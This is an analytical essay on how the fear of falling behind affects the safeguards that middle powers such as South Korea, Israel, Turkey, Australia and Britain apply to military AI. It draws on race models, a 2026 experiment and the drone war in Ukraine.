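# Middle Powers and Military AI: How the Fear of Falling Behind Affects Safety

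## Middle powers, military AI and the safeguards that speed can cost

A middle power is a state with significant military, economic or diplomatic influence that ranks below the great powers. There is no agreed list because scholars define the term differently. Some rank states by size and wealth and take those in the middle, while others reserve the term for states that work through coalitions, mediation and international institutions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Artificial intelligence beyond the superpowers* names Australia, France, Singapore and South Korea, prosperous countries with more capital than labour. Soliman (2025), in *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, names Turkey, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Hunter, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Lesser-Known Arms Race*, avoid the term and study six "non-major power developed states",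 including Israel, South Korea and Britain.

Israel and Turkey have the strength of middle powers but do not behave as many scholars expect middle powers to. Israel is usually at war or close to it, and it almost certainly has nuclear weapons, while one common definition covers only states that have renounced the nuclear arms race. Turkey belongs to NATO but fights its own campaigns in Iraq, Somalia and Syria and bargains with rival blocs, so some writers prefer to call it a "regional power" or "swing state". Britain's conduct fits better, but many still count it as a great power because of its nuclear arsenal and permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

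For military AI, it matters more whether a state can match the United States or China, and none of these countries can. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI (2026) puts 2025 military spending at $954 billion for the United States and an estimated $336 billion for China. Britain, Israel, South Korea, Australia and Turkey together spent about $250 billion.

### Software that advises, drones that people fly, weapons that choose

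Military AI is AI that armed forces use, from software that proposes targets to weapons that find and strike them. A decision-support system analyses data and suggests targets or actions, but formally leaves the decision to a person. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, started this way, with software that marked objects in drone footage for analysts to interpret.

A human crew operates a remotely piloted drone from a distance. The Bayraktar TB2, from the Turkish company Baykar, can take off, cruise and land on autopilot, but an operator on the ground picks the target and releases the weapon.

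An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Navies have had similar systems since the 1980s. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that the air and missile defences of a US warship have an automatic mode for attacks that arrive too fast for the crew to handle. Once sailors switch it on, the machine detects incoming missiles and shoots them down.

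Writers on the subject often confuse armed drones with autonomous weapons. Soliman lists the TB2 among "autonomous systems", but a person chooses its targets. Sales of the TB2 are therefore good evidence that armed drones are spreading but only indirect evidence about autonomous weapons. Scharre told Rodriguez that most of the drones over Ukraine were still under remote control. Loitering munitions cause the most confusion. These are armed drones that circle an area until a target appears and then destroy themselves in striking it. They are autonomous weapons if software chooses the targets but not if an operator confirms each one, and the wreckage may look the same in both cases.

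### Five safeguards and what they cost

Governments have five main ways to prevent such systems from causing unintended harm: testing before deployment, human review of attacks, legal review of new weapons, limits on exports, and acceptance of international rules. Each takes time, reduces sales or limits a government's freedom of action.

Testing means running a system in realistic conditions, with jamming, bad weather and an opponent who tries to fool it, until engineers know when it fails. For an aircraft this takes years. Machine learning systems are harder to test because their behaviour comes from training data and can change each time engineers retrain them. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) cites a 2019 RAND assessment that found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". It illustrates the effects of haste with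 a case that did not involve AI, the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, the V-22's managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a condition in which a rotor loses lift. In April 2000 that condition caused a V-22 crash that killed 19 people. A slow bureaucracy does not prevent such shortcuts. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from concept to first operational deployment, and the Pentagon still put it into production before its first test flight.

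In human review, a person checks a proposed target against other information, weighs the danger to civilians and can refuse the attack. This may take seconds for a drone operator with a tank on the screen, but days for analysts who must connect a building with a particular commander. Review lowers the rate of attack, and there may be no time for it against incoming missiles. Automated missile defences have made fatal mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. Crews were at the consoles both times, so a person's presence does not guarantee a real check. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, showed the value of one in 1983, when his warning system wrongly reported five American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more, and did not report the warning as an attack.

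A legal review determines whether a new weapon can ever be used lawfully. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges its parties to make this determination when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a weapon. Lawyers consider, among other things, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. The treaty sets no timetable, but the lawyers need test results, so a proper review cannot finish before testing does. A software update that changes how a weapon picks targets calls for a new review. A force that skips the review may learn only in combat that its weapon cannot distinguish fighters from civilians. Australia, Britain and South Korea are parties to the protocol. Israel and Turkey are not, so how they review weapons is largely up to them.

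Countries usually limit arms exports through licences. Officials consider the buyer, the likely use and the risk that the weapon will be passed on to someone else. This delays every sale, and a refusal may hand the contract to a competitor. Without such limits, weapons flow into wars that the seller cannot control. George, Djokic and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* that the Sudanese armed forces received armed drones, armoured vehicles and transport aircraft from at least five states, including Turkey, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Know-how also spreads, and licences do not cover what veterans have learned. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point to drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, though they add that the knowledge spreading so far is human skill and not AI.

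International rules commit a state to limits that others share, through a treaty or a looser declaration. States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, and at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which produce non-binding documents. Agreement takes years, and a government that accepts a limit gives up options that a rival outside the agreement keeps. Scharre contrasts automated warfare with stock trading to show the danger of having no rules. Regulators' circuit breakers halt the market when trading algorithms set off a crash, but no regulator can halt two automated forces that have begun firing at each other.

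### Arms race or security dilemma

People who want to drop these safeguards often say that there is an AI arms race on. Scharre argues that there is not. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a battleship or missile that a rival can count, and most of the money going into it is private and has nothing to do with weapons. He also argues that military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race. The political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race in 1979 as simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states, driven by the rivalry between them. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 to 25. American military AI research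 came to about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In the 2025 interview Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and spoke of an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race.

A recent US budget request casts some doubt on that arithmetic. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare office, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The whole defence request was 42 per cent larger than the year before, well above Wallace's threshold. But this is only a request, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) notes that just $1 billion of the office's money was in the base budget. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October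 that the start-up money for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command depends on a separate bill that may not pass. An arms race also requires a second country to meet the threshold, and Chinese military spending grew 7.4 per cent in 2025, which is fast but below it.

None of the five middle powers reached 10 per cent that year. Israel is the closest to an exception, as its spending was still 97 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2022, according to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *SIPRI global military spending rise continues*. That is about 25 per cent a year, within Wallace's range. But fighting a war explains the increase better than an arms race does, and Iran's recorded spending fell in both 2024 and 2025, although the official figures almost certainly understate what it spends.

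So the middle powers pass the spending test, but the test may miss the danger, because a government can cut a testing programme in half without spending an extra dollar. Scharre therefore prefers an older idea, the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so that they arm too. The political scientist Robert Jervis stated it in its best-known form in 1978. Making a rival feel less safe is not bad in itself, since the new weapon may deter that rival. The harm comes from how the rival responds. Germany's interest in poison gas before its use in the First World War came partly from fear of French work on it, and both sides ended up with more suffering and no great advantage. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, raised the same problem for AI when he asked what the United States should do if its competitors handed decisions to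 machines that were worse than people but faster.

Some writers still use the phrase "arms race". Kempkey and colleagues think arms-race dynamics are already observable in military AI, and Scharre himself allows that there could be an "arms race in speed", in the loose sense in which biologists use the term for predators and prey. But a 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs argued that the real danger for each country was the belief in a race, rather than falling behind, because that belief would push everyone to field unsafe systems. If that is right, a minister who announces an arms race makes the use of unsafe systems more likely.

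### Five states compared

The fear of falling behind depends on who is ahead, who would help in a war and what a country can build for itself. In the table, export ranks and import shares are for major arms in 2021–25 and come from George and colleagues. Arms revenues are for 2024 and cover only firms among the world's top 100 arms producers. They come from SIPRI and, for Turkey, from bianet's *Five companies from Turkey ranked among world’s highest-earning arms producers*.

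| State | Main threat | Main ally | Home arms industry | Military spending, 2025 (real change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles | United States (93% of arms imports) | 9th largest exporter; four large firms, $14.1bn | $47.8bn (+2.6%) |
| Israel | Iran and the armed groups it backs | United States (68%) | 7th; three large firms, $16.2bn | $48.3bn (−4.9%) |
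| Turkey | Kurdish armed groups; rivalry with Greece | NATO, but it buys mainly from Germany, Spain and Italy | 11th; five large firms, $10.1bn | $30.0bn (+7.2%) |
| Australia | China's military build-up | United States (85%) | 22nd; small | $35.3bn (+3.0%) |
| Britain | Russia | United States (85%) and the rest of NATO | 8th; large and long established | $89.0bn (−2.0%) |

A country can depend on American weapons and still have a strong arms industry. South Korea buys nearly all its imported arms from the United States and is also Poland's largest arms supplier. The United States provides about the same share of Britain's arms imports as of Australia's, yet Britain exports more than ten times as many arms as Australia.

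### Brakes and accelerants

Middle powers can slow or speed the spread of autonomous weapons. A state is a brake if its actions slow others' fielding of these weapons or tighten the limits on them, and an accelerant if its actions speed others' fielding, give more actors access to the weapons or loosen the limits.

Both tests concern a state's effect on other countries. A country that keeps careful human review while its neighbours abandon it has behaved well but has slowed nobody. It becomes a brake if other governments adopt its testing methods, if it persuades them to sign a limit, or if it refuses a sale and the buyer goes without. A state is an accelerant if it sells autonomous weapons, blocks a rule, or uses such weapons in a war in ways that other armies then copy. A speech counts as neither unless it changes what someone does. Kempkey and colleagues judge it likely that wars below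 the great-power level speed up military AI competition by showing what works and spreading it. They are much less sure that such wars make a loss of control over advanced AI more likely.

A state can be both a brake and an accelerant. Hosting the 2024 REAIM summit, where 61 countries endorsed a non-binding document, makes South Korea a modest brake. Its rank as an arms exporter does not by itself make it an accelerant, because its orders are mostly for tanks, other armoured vehicles and artillery. If it sold a weapon that picks its own targets, it would also be an accelerant, despite having hosted the summit.

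### Behind whom?

"Falling behind" can mean three things, and each affects different safeguards. The most immediate fear is of falling behind a neighbour. SIPRI attributes South Korea's 2025 increase in military spending largely to systems for missile defence, pre-emptive strike and retaliation against North Korea, and Greek planners have similar concerns about Turkish drones. When an enemy's missiles could arrive within minutes, human review and long test programmes seem too slow.

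A great power's allies worry more than its enemies do about falling behind it. Australia and Britain fear that their forces will lack interoperability, the ability to share data, software and weapons with American forces in a joint war. This puts pressure on them to adopt the same systems as the United States at the same time, with whatever testing and review the United States thought sufficient.

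Commercial fear is the fear of losing customers. In 2021–25 Israel passed Britain in the arms export ranking for the first time and supplied 55 per cent of Germany's arms imports. South Korea supplied 47 per cent of Poland's, ahead of the United States with 44 per cent. Such exporters have reason to worry that a rival will deliver faster or license more loosely, even when no army threatens them, and export limits are the first safeguard to come under pressure.

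## Why a competitor who is behind takes more risk

Hostile neighbours, allies and exporters all worry about being behind, and people usually assume that this worry makes them careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) gives the best-known formal version of that assumption. In it, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first truly powerful AI, and note that the same reasoning applies to other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever develops them first.

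### The 2013 model

Each team starts with a fixed capability, c, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team and counts as 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

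Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race. To overtake, the second team must give up enough safety to make up the gap in capability, so its own safety has to fall just below s − gap, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − gap to the second team. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s, because the leader then succeeds with probability s. Overtaking pays only if s − gap is greater than (1 − e) × s, which rearranges to s > gap ÷ e. The leader can go up to that point and no further:

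leader's safety = gap ÷ enmity (or 1, if the division gives more than 1)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below 0.2, for an expected payoff of just below 0.2. Staying behind gives it 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the second team would overtake, because winning would give it almost 0.3 and staying behind only 0.25. If the gap halves to 0.1, the leader's safety halves to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. At a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

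Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also find that the second team chooses (1 − e) times the leader's safety, where e is enmity. If e is 0.5 and the leader's safety is 0.4, the second team's is 0.2. The team that is behind therefore takes more risk whenever enmity is above zero. But in this version of the model it always loses, so its carelessness never causes the disaster. The harm comes from the leader, which gives up safety to stay ahead.

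In this model, a third-placed team does not change the outcome. It would have to cut its safety even further than the second team to win, so if overtaking is not worthwhile for the second team, it cannot be for the third. If the leader's safety is 0.4 and the third team is 0.3 behind in capability, the third team could win only with a safety below 0.1, which is worth less to it than the 0.2 it gets by staying behind. Armstrong and colleagues warn that extra teams raise the average danger across races in which capabilities are assigned at random, because the top two are likely to be closer when there are more teams. If the highest possible capability equals the enmity, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. A newcomer far behind the United States and China would therefore not make their race more dangerous in this model, but one that arrived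 just behind the leader would.

A team's choice of safety also depends on what it knows about its rival. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c ÷ (1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where c is its capability and e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses 0.6 and a team with 0.3 chooses 0.2. The weaker team takes more risk because it guesses that it is probably behind. The table shows the average chance of disaster in a two-team race, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. When the maximum capability is higher, skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

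| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5, capability 0 to 0.5 | Enmity 1, capability 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 78% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but a defence ministry usually has some idea of what it can build, so the useful comparison is between the last two rows. Secrecy is less safe than openness in the less hostile race but safer in the more hostile one.

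Enmity is easier to change than capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a pledge that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every team values the causes as much as its own success, the effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A leader with a capability lead of 0.2 can then raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.8. No government can donate half of a military advantage, but allies do something similar when they share weapons and intelligence.

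### Luck and the point of giving up

Real races involve luck, and a team with a slightly lower score sometimes wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore made the chance of winning depend on the difference in scores and on how decisive that difference is, so the team that is behind can win and its carelessness matters. With low decisiveness (1 on their scale), a team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time. With decisiveness at 6, it wins 77 per cent.

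A race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that luck has less effect on who wins, because cutting corners then improves a competitor's chances more. Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. In one modeled example with an enmity of 0.9, a race in which each side knows the other's capability is safer than a secret one up to a decisiveness of 6 and more dangerous above that.

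Luck is another reason the side that is behind can gain more from recklessness. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by a fixed factor. If the frontrunner would win 73 per cent of the time when both paused, and the factor were about 2.7, racing alone would raise the frontrunner's chance from 73 to 88 per cent and the laggard's from 27 to 50. Both would give up the same amount of safety, but the laggard would gain 23 percentage points and the frontrunner 15. A laggard with almost no chance of winning would gain little, since racing alone would raise a 2 per cent chance to only 5.

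A competitor should take the most risk when it is behind, but not hopelessly behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reaches a similar result with a model in which states can delay deploying a technology while they learn to use it more safely. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it deploys the technology before it understands it, and the danger to both sides falls if it catches up.

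That last finding contradicts the 2013 model, in which a smaller gap always means less safety. The results differ because the newer model lets a state wait. A state that has drawn level can compete with a version it understands, so it has less need to gamble. In the 2013 model, nobody learns anything, and a team gets faster only by being less safe. The newer model seems to fit peacetime better, since an army under fire often cannot leave a system in testing for another year.

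Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can backfire. If states are holding back from the riskiest version, they may start using it once it improves, and the extra use can cancel the safety benefit. For example, an army that had kept people in charge could stop doing so if its target-recognition program became more reliable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev said that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Because the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Argentina and Brazil, which had the skill to build nuclear weapons, knew how far behind the nuclear powers they were and stayed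 out of the race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, so no rival raced to match them.

The cases are suggestive, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the model. The missile case also measures how many missiles were built rather than how safe they were.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions neither side gains by breaking the deal, so it needs no outside enforcer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without the bomb a similar bargain, with help on civilian nuclear technology in return.

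### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down. Several economists have since modelled when rival companies would slow down, and the question of whether a laggard would cooperate also applies to states.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop a technology while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race if the danger is small and slow down voluntarily if it is large. In between, either outcome can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When they slow down, the leader pauses and the follower continues at full speed until it catches up.

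A competitor who is behind and races does no harm there, because all the danger comes from the most advanced technology. But an army that is behind still fields the weapons it has, and a badly tested drone is dangerous even if another army has a better one. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races get more dangerous the more the loser's safety matters to the outcome, and for weapons it matters a great deal.

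Secrecy makes slowing down harder, since a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms would stop if they were sure their rivals would too, but each suspects the other of being a fanatic who never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm then loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first.

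Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds that each racer considers only its own share of the danger it creates. Gan's main scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, and a common limit on research would lengthen it to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the limit, its rivals slow down part of the way and the danger falls much less than under a common limit. A middle power that keeps its safeguards while its rivals drop theirs is in that lab's position.

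### The 2026 experiment

All of this assumes that people behave as the equations require, and few studies have tested this directly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analyses the choices of 338 people who were recruited online and paired to play rival companies in a technology race.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

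Only a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback", which wiped out everything the player had earned. The risk of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had played Unsafe half the time ran a 30 per cent risk.

The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that people would play more safely under a 90 per cent maximum than under a 60 per cent one, and that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would predict Unsafe play. But players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the first two, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

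They then looked for other patterns and found the results that gave the paper its title. These results deserve less confidence than a prediction made beforehand, because searching through many patterns will turn up some by chance.

The clearest result was that players copied each other, a small-scale version of the security dilemma. In the fullest version of the analysis, players were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A player who would otherwise have played Unsafe half the time would do so about 65 per cent of the time after a rival's Unsafe move.

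Position in the race mattered less. After a round in which both players had played Safe, each step of lead lowered the chance of playing Unsafe, for example from 50 per cent to 43 per cent (coefficient −0.296). This effect is barely significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out what a player did in the first round, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant (p = 0.113).

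The effect also reverses after a player's own Unsafe move. The analysis includes an interaction term of +0.466 that applies only in that case. Adding it to −0.296 gives +0.170, so a player who has just played Unsafe is more likely to do so again when further ahead.

| Previous round | Effect of one step of lead | A 50% chance of playing Unsafe becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Own move Safe, rival's Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
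| Own move Unsafe, rival's Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The rules of the game suggest why. Every move advances a player at least one step, and an Unsafe move adds half a step, so the player who is ahead has always played Unsafe more often. A lead of one step means two more Unsafe moves than the rival. A leader who has just played Safe may be protecting the prize, while one who has just played Unsafe probably plays that way most of the time and keeps doing so.

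Fernández Domingos and Han also report that winners played Unsafe more on average than losers. The same rule guarantees this result, whatever the players were thinking. Without the interaction terms, the effect of a lead is slightly positive (+0.065) and not significant. Across all situations, then, the experiment does not show that people who were behind took more risks.

Even the evidence for copying is uncertain. In a second analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others overall, the effect of a rival's Unsafe move drops to 0.282 and falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start. The researchers warn against reading the figures as cause and effect.

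The setback rule also makes it harder to attribute Unsafe moves from behind to fear. In a nine-round game with a 60 per cent maximum risk, each Unsafe move adds about 7 points to the winner's risk of losing everything. The winner therefore loses around 7 units on average for an immediate gain of 1.4. A player who is sure to lose gets the 1.4 and risks nothing. Some of those who played Unsafe from behind may have noticed this and acted on it without fear.

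Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI models play the same game, and the models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. This is weak evidence that the rules alone do not produce one pattern, and weaker still because some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score.

### How far this fits states

A middle power is usually racing a neighbour. The 2013 formula depends on the gap and the enmity between two particular rivals, not on how far both are behind the United States. If a state is 0.1 behind a neighbour with which it has an enmity of 0.9, the neighbour's safety is 0.11 and its own is about 0.01. If the same state is 0.6 behind an American ally, with an enmity of 0.1, neither is under any pressure to cut corners. If the formula is roughly right, the least careful races could be regional ones between countries far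 from the frontier. Neighbours also hide what they have, so they could make the sort of mistake the US Air Force made in 1957.

None of these models includes a laggard that worries the leader will stop working with it. Britain and Australia fear falling behind the United States because they might be unable to fight alongside American forces. The models imply that they should be relaxed about an American lead, because enmity between allies is low and neither country would regard that lead as a defeat.

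States can also buy AI systems they cannot build. In the 2013 model, a team's capability is fixed and it can speed up only by giving up safety, whereas a government with money can raise its capability in a single purchase. The supplier may already have tested the system, in which case the buyer can catch up without cutting safety. But the purchase can still make a neighbour that is ahead less careful. In the model, if a laggard's purchase narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.1, the neighbour's safety halves, although the laggard has done nothing reckless. The supplier's tests may also be a poor guide to how a system behaves in the buyer's terrain or against the buyer's enemies, so a hurried buyer can skip safeguards as easily as a hurried developer.

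A state with a strong ally can give up on some weapons, leaving the most advanced systems to that ally and waiting. It is harder to give up on military AI as a whole, because almost anyone can get the cheapest systems. A state with no hope of matching American software can still put a simple targeting program on a small drone. The competition also has no end point at which the loser can stop. The models have a single prize, while armies field one system after another and the lead can change hands. If no single system decides much, decisiveness is low and the pressure to cut corners should be weak. That pressure grows when a government believes, rightly or wrongly, that the next system will settle the next war.

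The 2013 model and the experiment differ most from military AI in who gets hurt. In the model, a disaster ruins every team, and only that prospect makes any of them careful. In the experiment, the risk fell on the player who took it. But when an army's targeting software mistakes a family for a group of fighters, the dead are often foreigners, and the army may still win the battle. In the 2013 model, a team that lost nothing from a disaster would have no reason to choose any safety, however large its lead.

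Real armies do suffer some of the harm when their weapons fail, as when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. They also answer to courts, allies and voters, to varying degrees. But some failures hurt them less than others, and the fear of falling behind will probably do most damage to the safeguards against those failures. Under pressure, armies are likely to keep most of the tests that stop a weapon from killing its own crew, but to cut back sooner on human review of targets, which mostly protects people on the other side.

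## How the wars in Ukraine and Iran alarm countries that are not fighting

A war elsewhere helps a defence ministry judge how far behind it is, which it can only guess in peacetime. Officers watch a weapon work in combat and see that their own stocks hold nothing like it. Their government then finds the money to buy one, or a partner who already has it. A five-year test programme then looks like a risk in itself, because the armies at war are changing their weapons every few months.

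This reasoning can go wrong at any step. Soldiers post videos of the drones that hit and rarely of the ones that fail. A weapon that works against vehicles on open farmland may be little use to a country whose most likely war is at sea. An army under attack also has a reason to hurry that the countries admiring it do not. If Ukraine holds back a half-tested drone for a year, some of its soldiers will probably die for lack of it, while the same delay in Germany or Japan in peacetime would probably kill nobody.

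### Ukraine's drones and the data behind them

Remote pilots steer most of the small attack drones in Ukraine using video from an onboard camera. The radio link tends to fail as a drone nears its target, because the drone descends and jammers are concentrated around valuable targets. Both sides have therefore fitted some drones with a small computer that can finish the attack. The pilot marks a target while the picture is still good, and the software then tracks it from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails. Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, carries an Nvidia module to recognise targets in this last phase.

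When a person has chosen the target, this kind of drone is not an autonomous weapon. But a pilot who loses the link can no longer call off the attack, so the software will continue it even if a child walks into view in the last three seconds.

The war has also cut development cycles from years to months, according to Kempkey and colleagues, because armies now prove new systems in combat instead of on a test range. Combat is in some ways the better test, since the jamming and the enemy are real, and it quickly shows whether a drone hits what it aims at. It is much worse at showing whether the drone should have aimed there, because nobody can cross the front line to check who was hit.

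Ukraine also uses its drone footage to train AI models. People label the objects in each image, and engineers adjust a model until its labels match theirs. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and in 2024 was flagging roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week, or one every 50 seconds. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports later figures from Ukraine's defence ministry, which says that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time.

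The 70 per cent figure is easy to misread because it measures the share of targets the systems help to find, not how often they mistake something else for a target. Software that flagged every vehicle in sight would find all the tanks, but it would also flag every tractor. A lawyer or a test engineer would want to know the error rate, but an officer impressed by the 70 per cent may not think to ask for it.

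### Britain gets access to the archive

On 24 August 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed an agreement in Kyiv that makes Britain the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, the platform that holds this data. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, says thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors feeding the platform have captured millions of objects, including tanks, artillery, infantry and Shahed attack drones. In return for access, Ukraine gets help from British universities, researchers and technology companies.

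Three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, already have pilot projects. The first trial combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor that will guard a British defence site against protesters and people gathering intelligence. Another project will explore low-power chips for future drones and robots. Neither is a weapon, despite the announcement's talk of shaping the battlefield.

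The deal still fits the pattern closely. Britain is not at war, Ukraine has something Britain lacks, and ministers present the partnership as a way to speed up development. Burnham said it would "accelerate the development of capabilities".

Countries can develop military AI faster without taking less care. Antoniuk reports that British companies and researchers may use the data to test AI systems as well as to train them. Images from a real front, with smoke, snow and camouflage, would let engineers find out when a model fails before any soldier depends on it, and few countries at peace have such material. But people may trust the data too much. The images show Russian equipment in Ukrainian terrain, often in places that most civilians have left. A model that scores well on them could do badly in a port or a crowded suburb, and engineers could not tell this from its score.

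### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that a Russian drone with no pilot had killed three civilians on 6 July in an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, explains why Ukrainian specialists think the drone was fully autonomous.

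The drones in these attacks had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three was in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. Investigators found that the drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the specialists could see the terrain images it used to stay on course. They say they could also tell from its code what kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. They believe an operator sends a drone like this towards a place, such as a petrol station, and the software picks the exact target, such as a propane tank, when it arrives.

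If they are right, this was an autonomous weapon. Until then, according to Meduza, the two armies had used machine vision at scale only to finish attacks on targets that a person had already chosen. But almost all the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an obvious interest in the story. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed people.

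It is less clear that autonomy caused the deaths. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering shrapnel, so the software may never have chosen what to hit. A person had already sent an explosive to a city petrol station where customers were likely to be. A human pilot could have done the same, but could also have looked at the screen and called off the attack.

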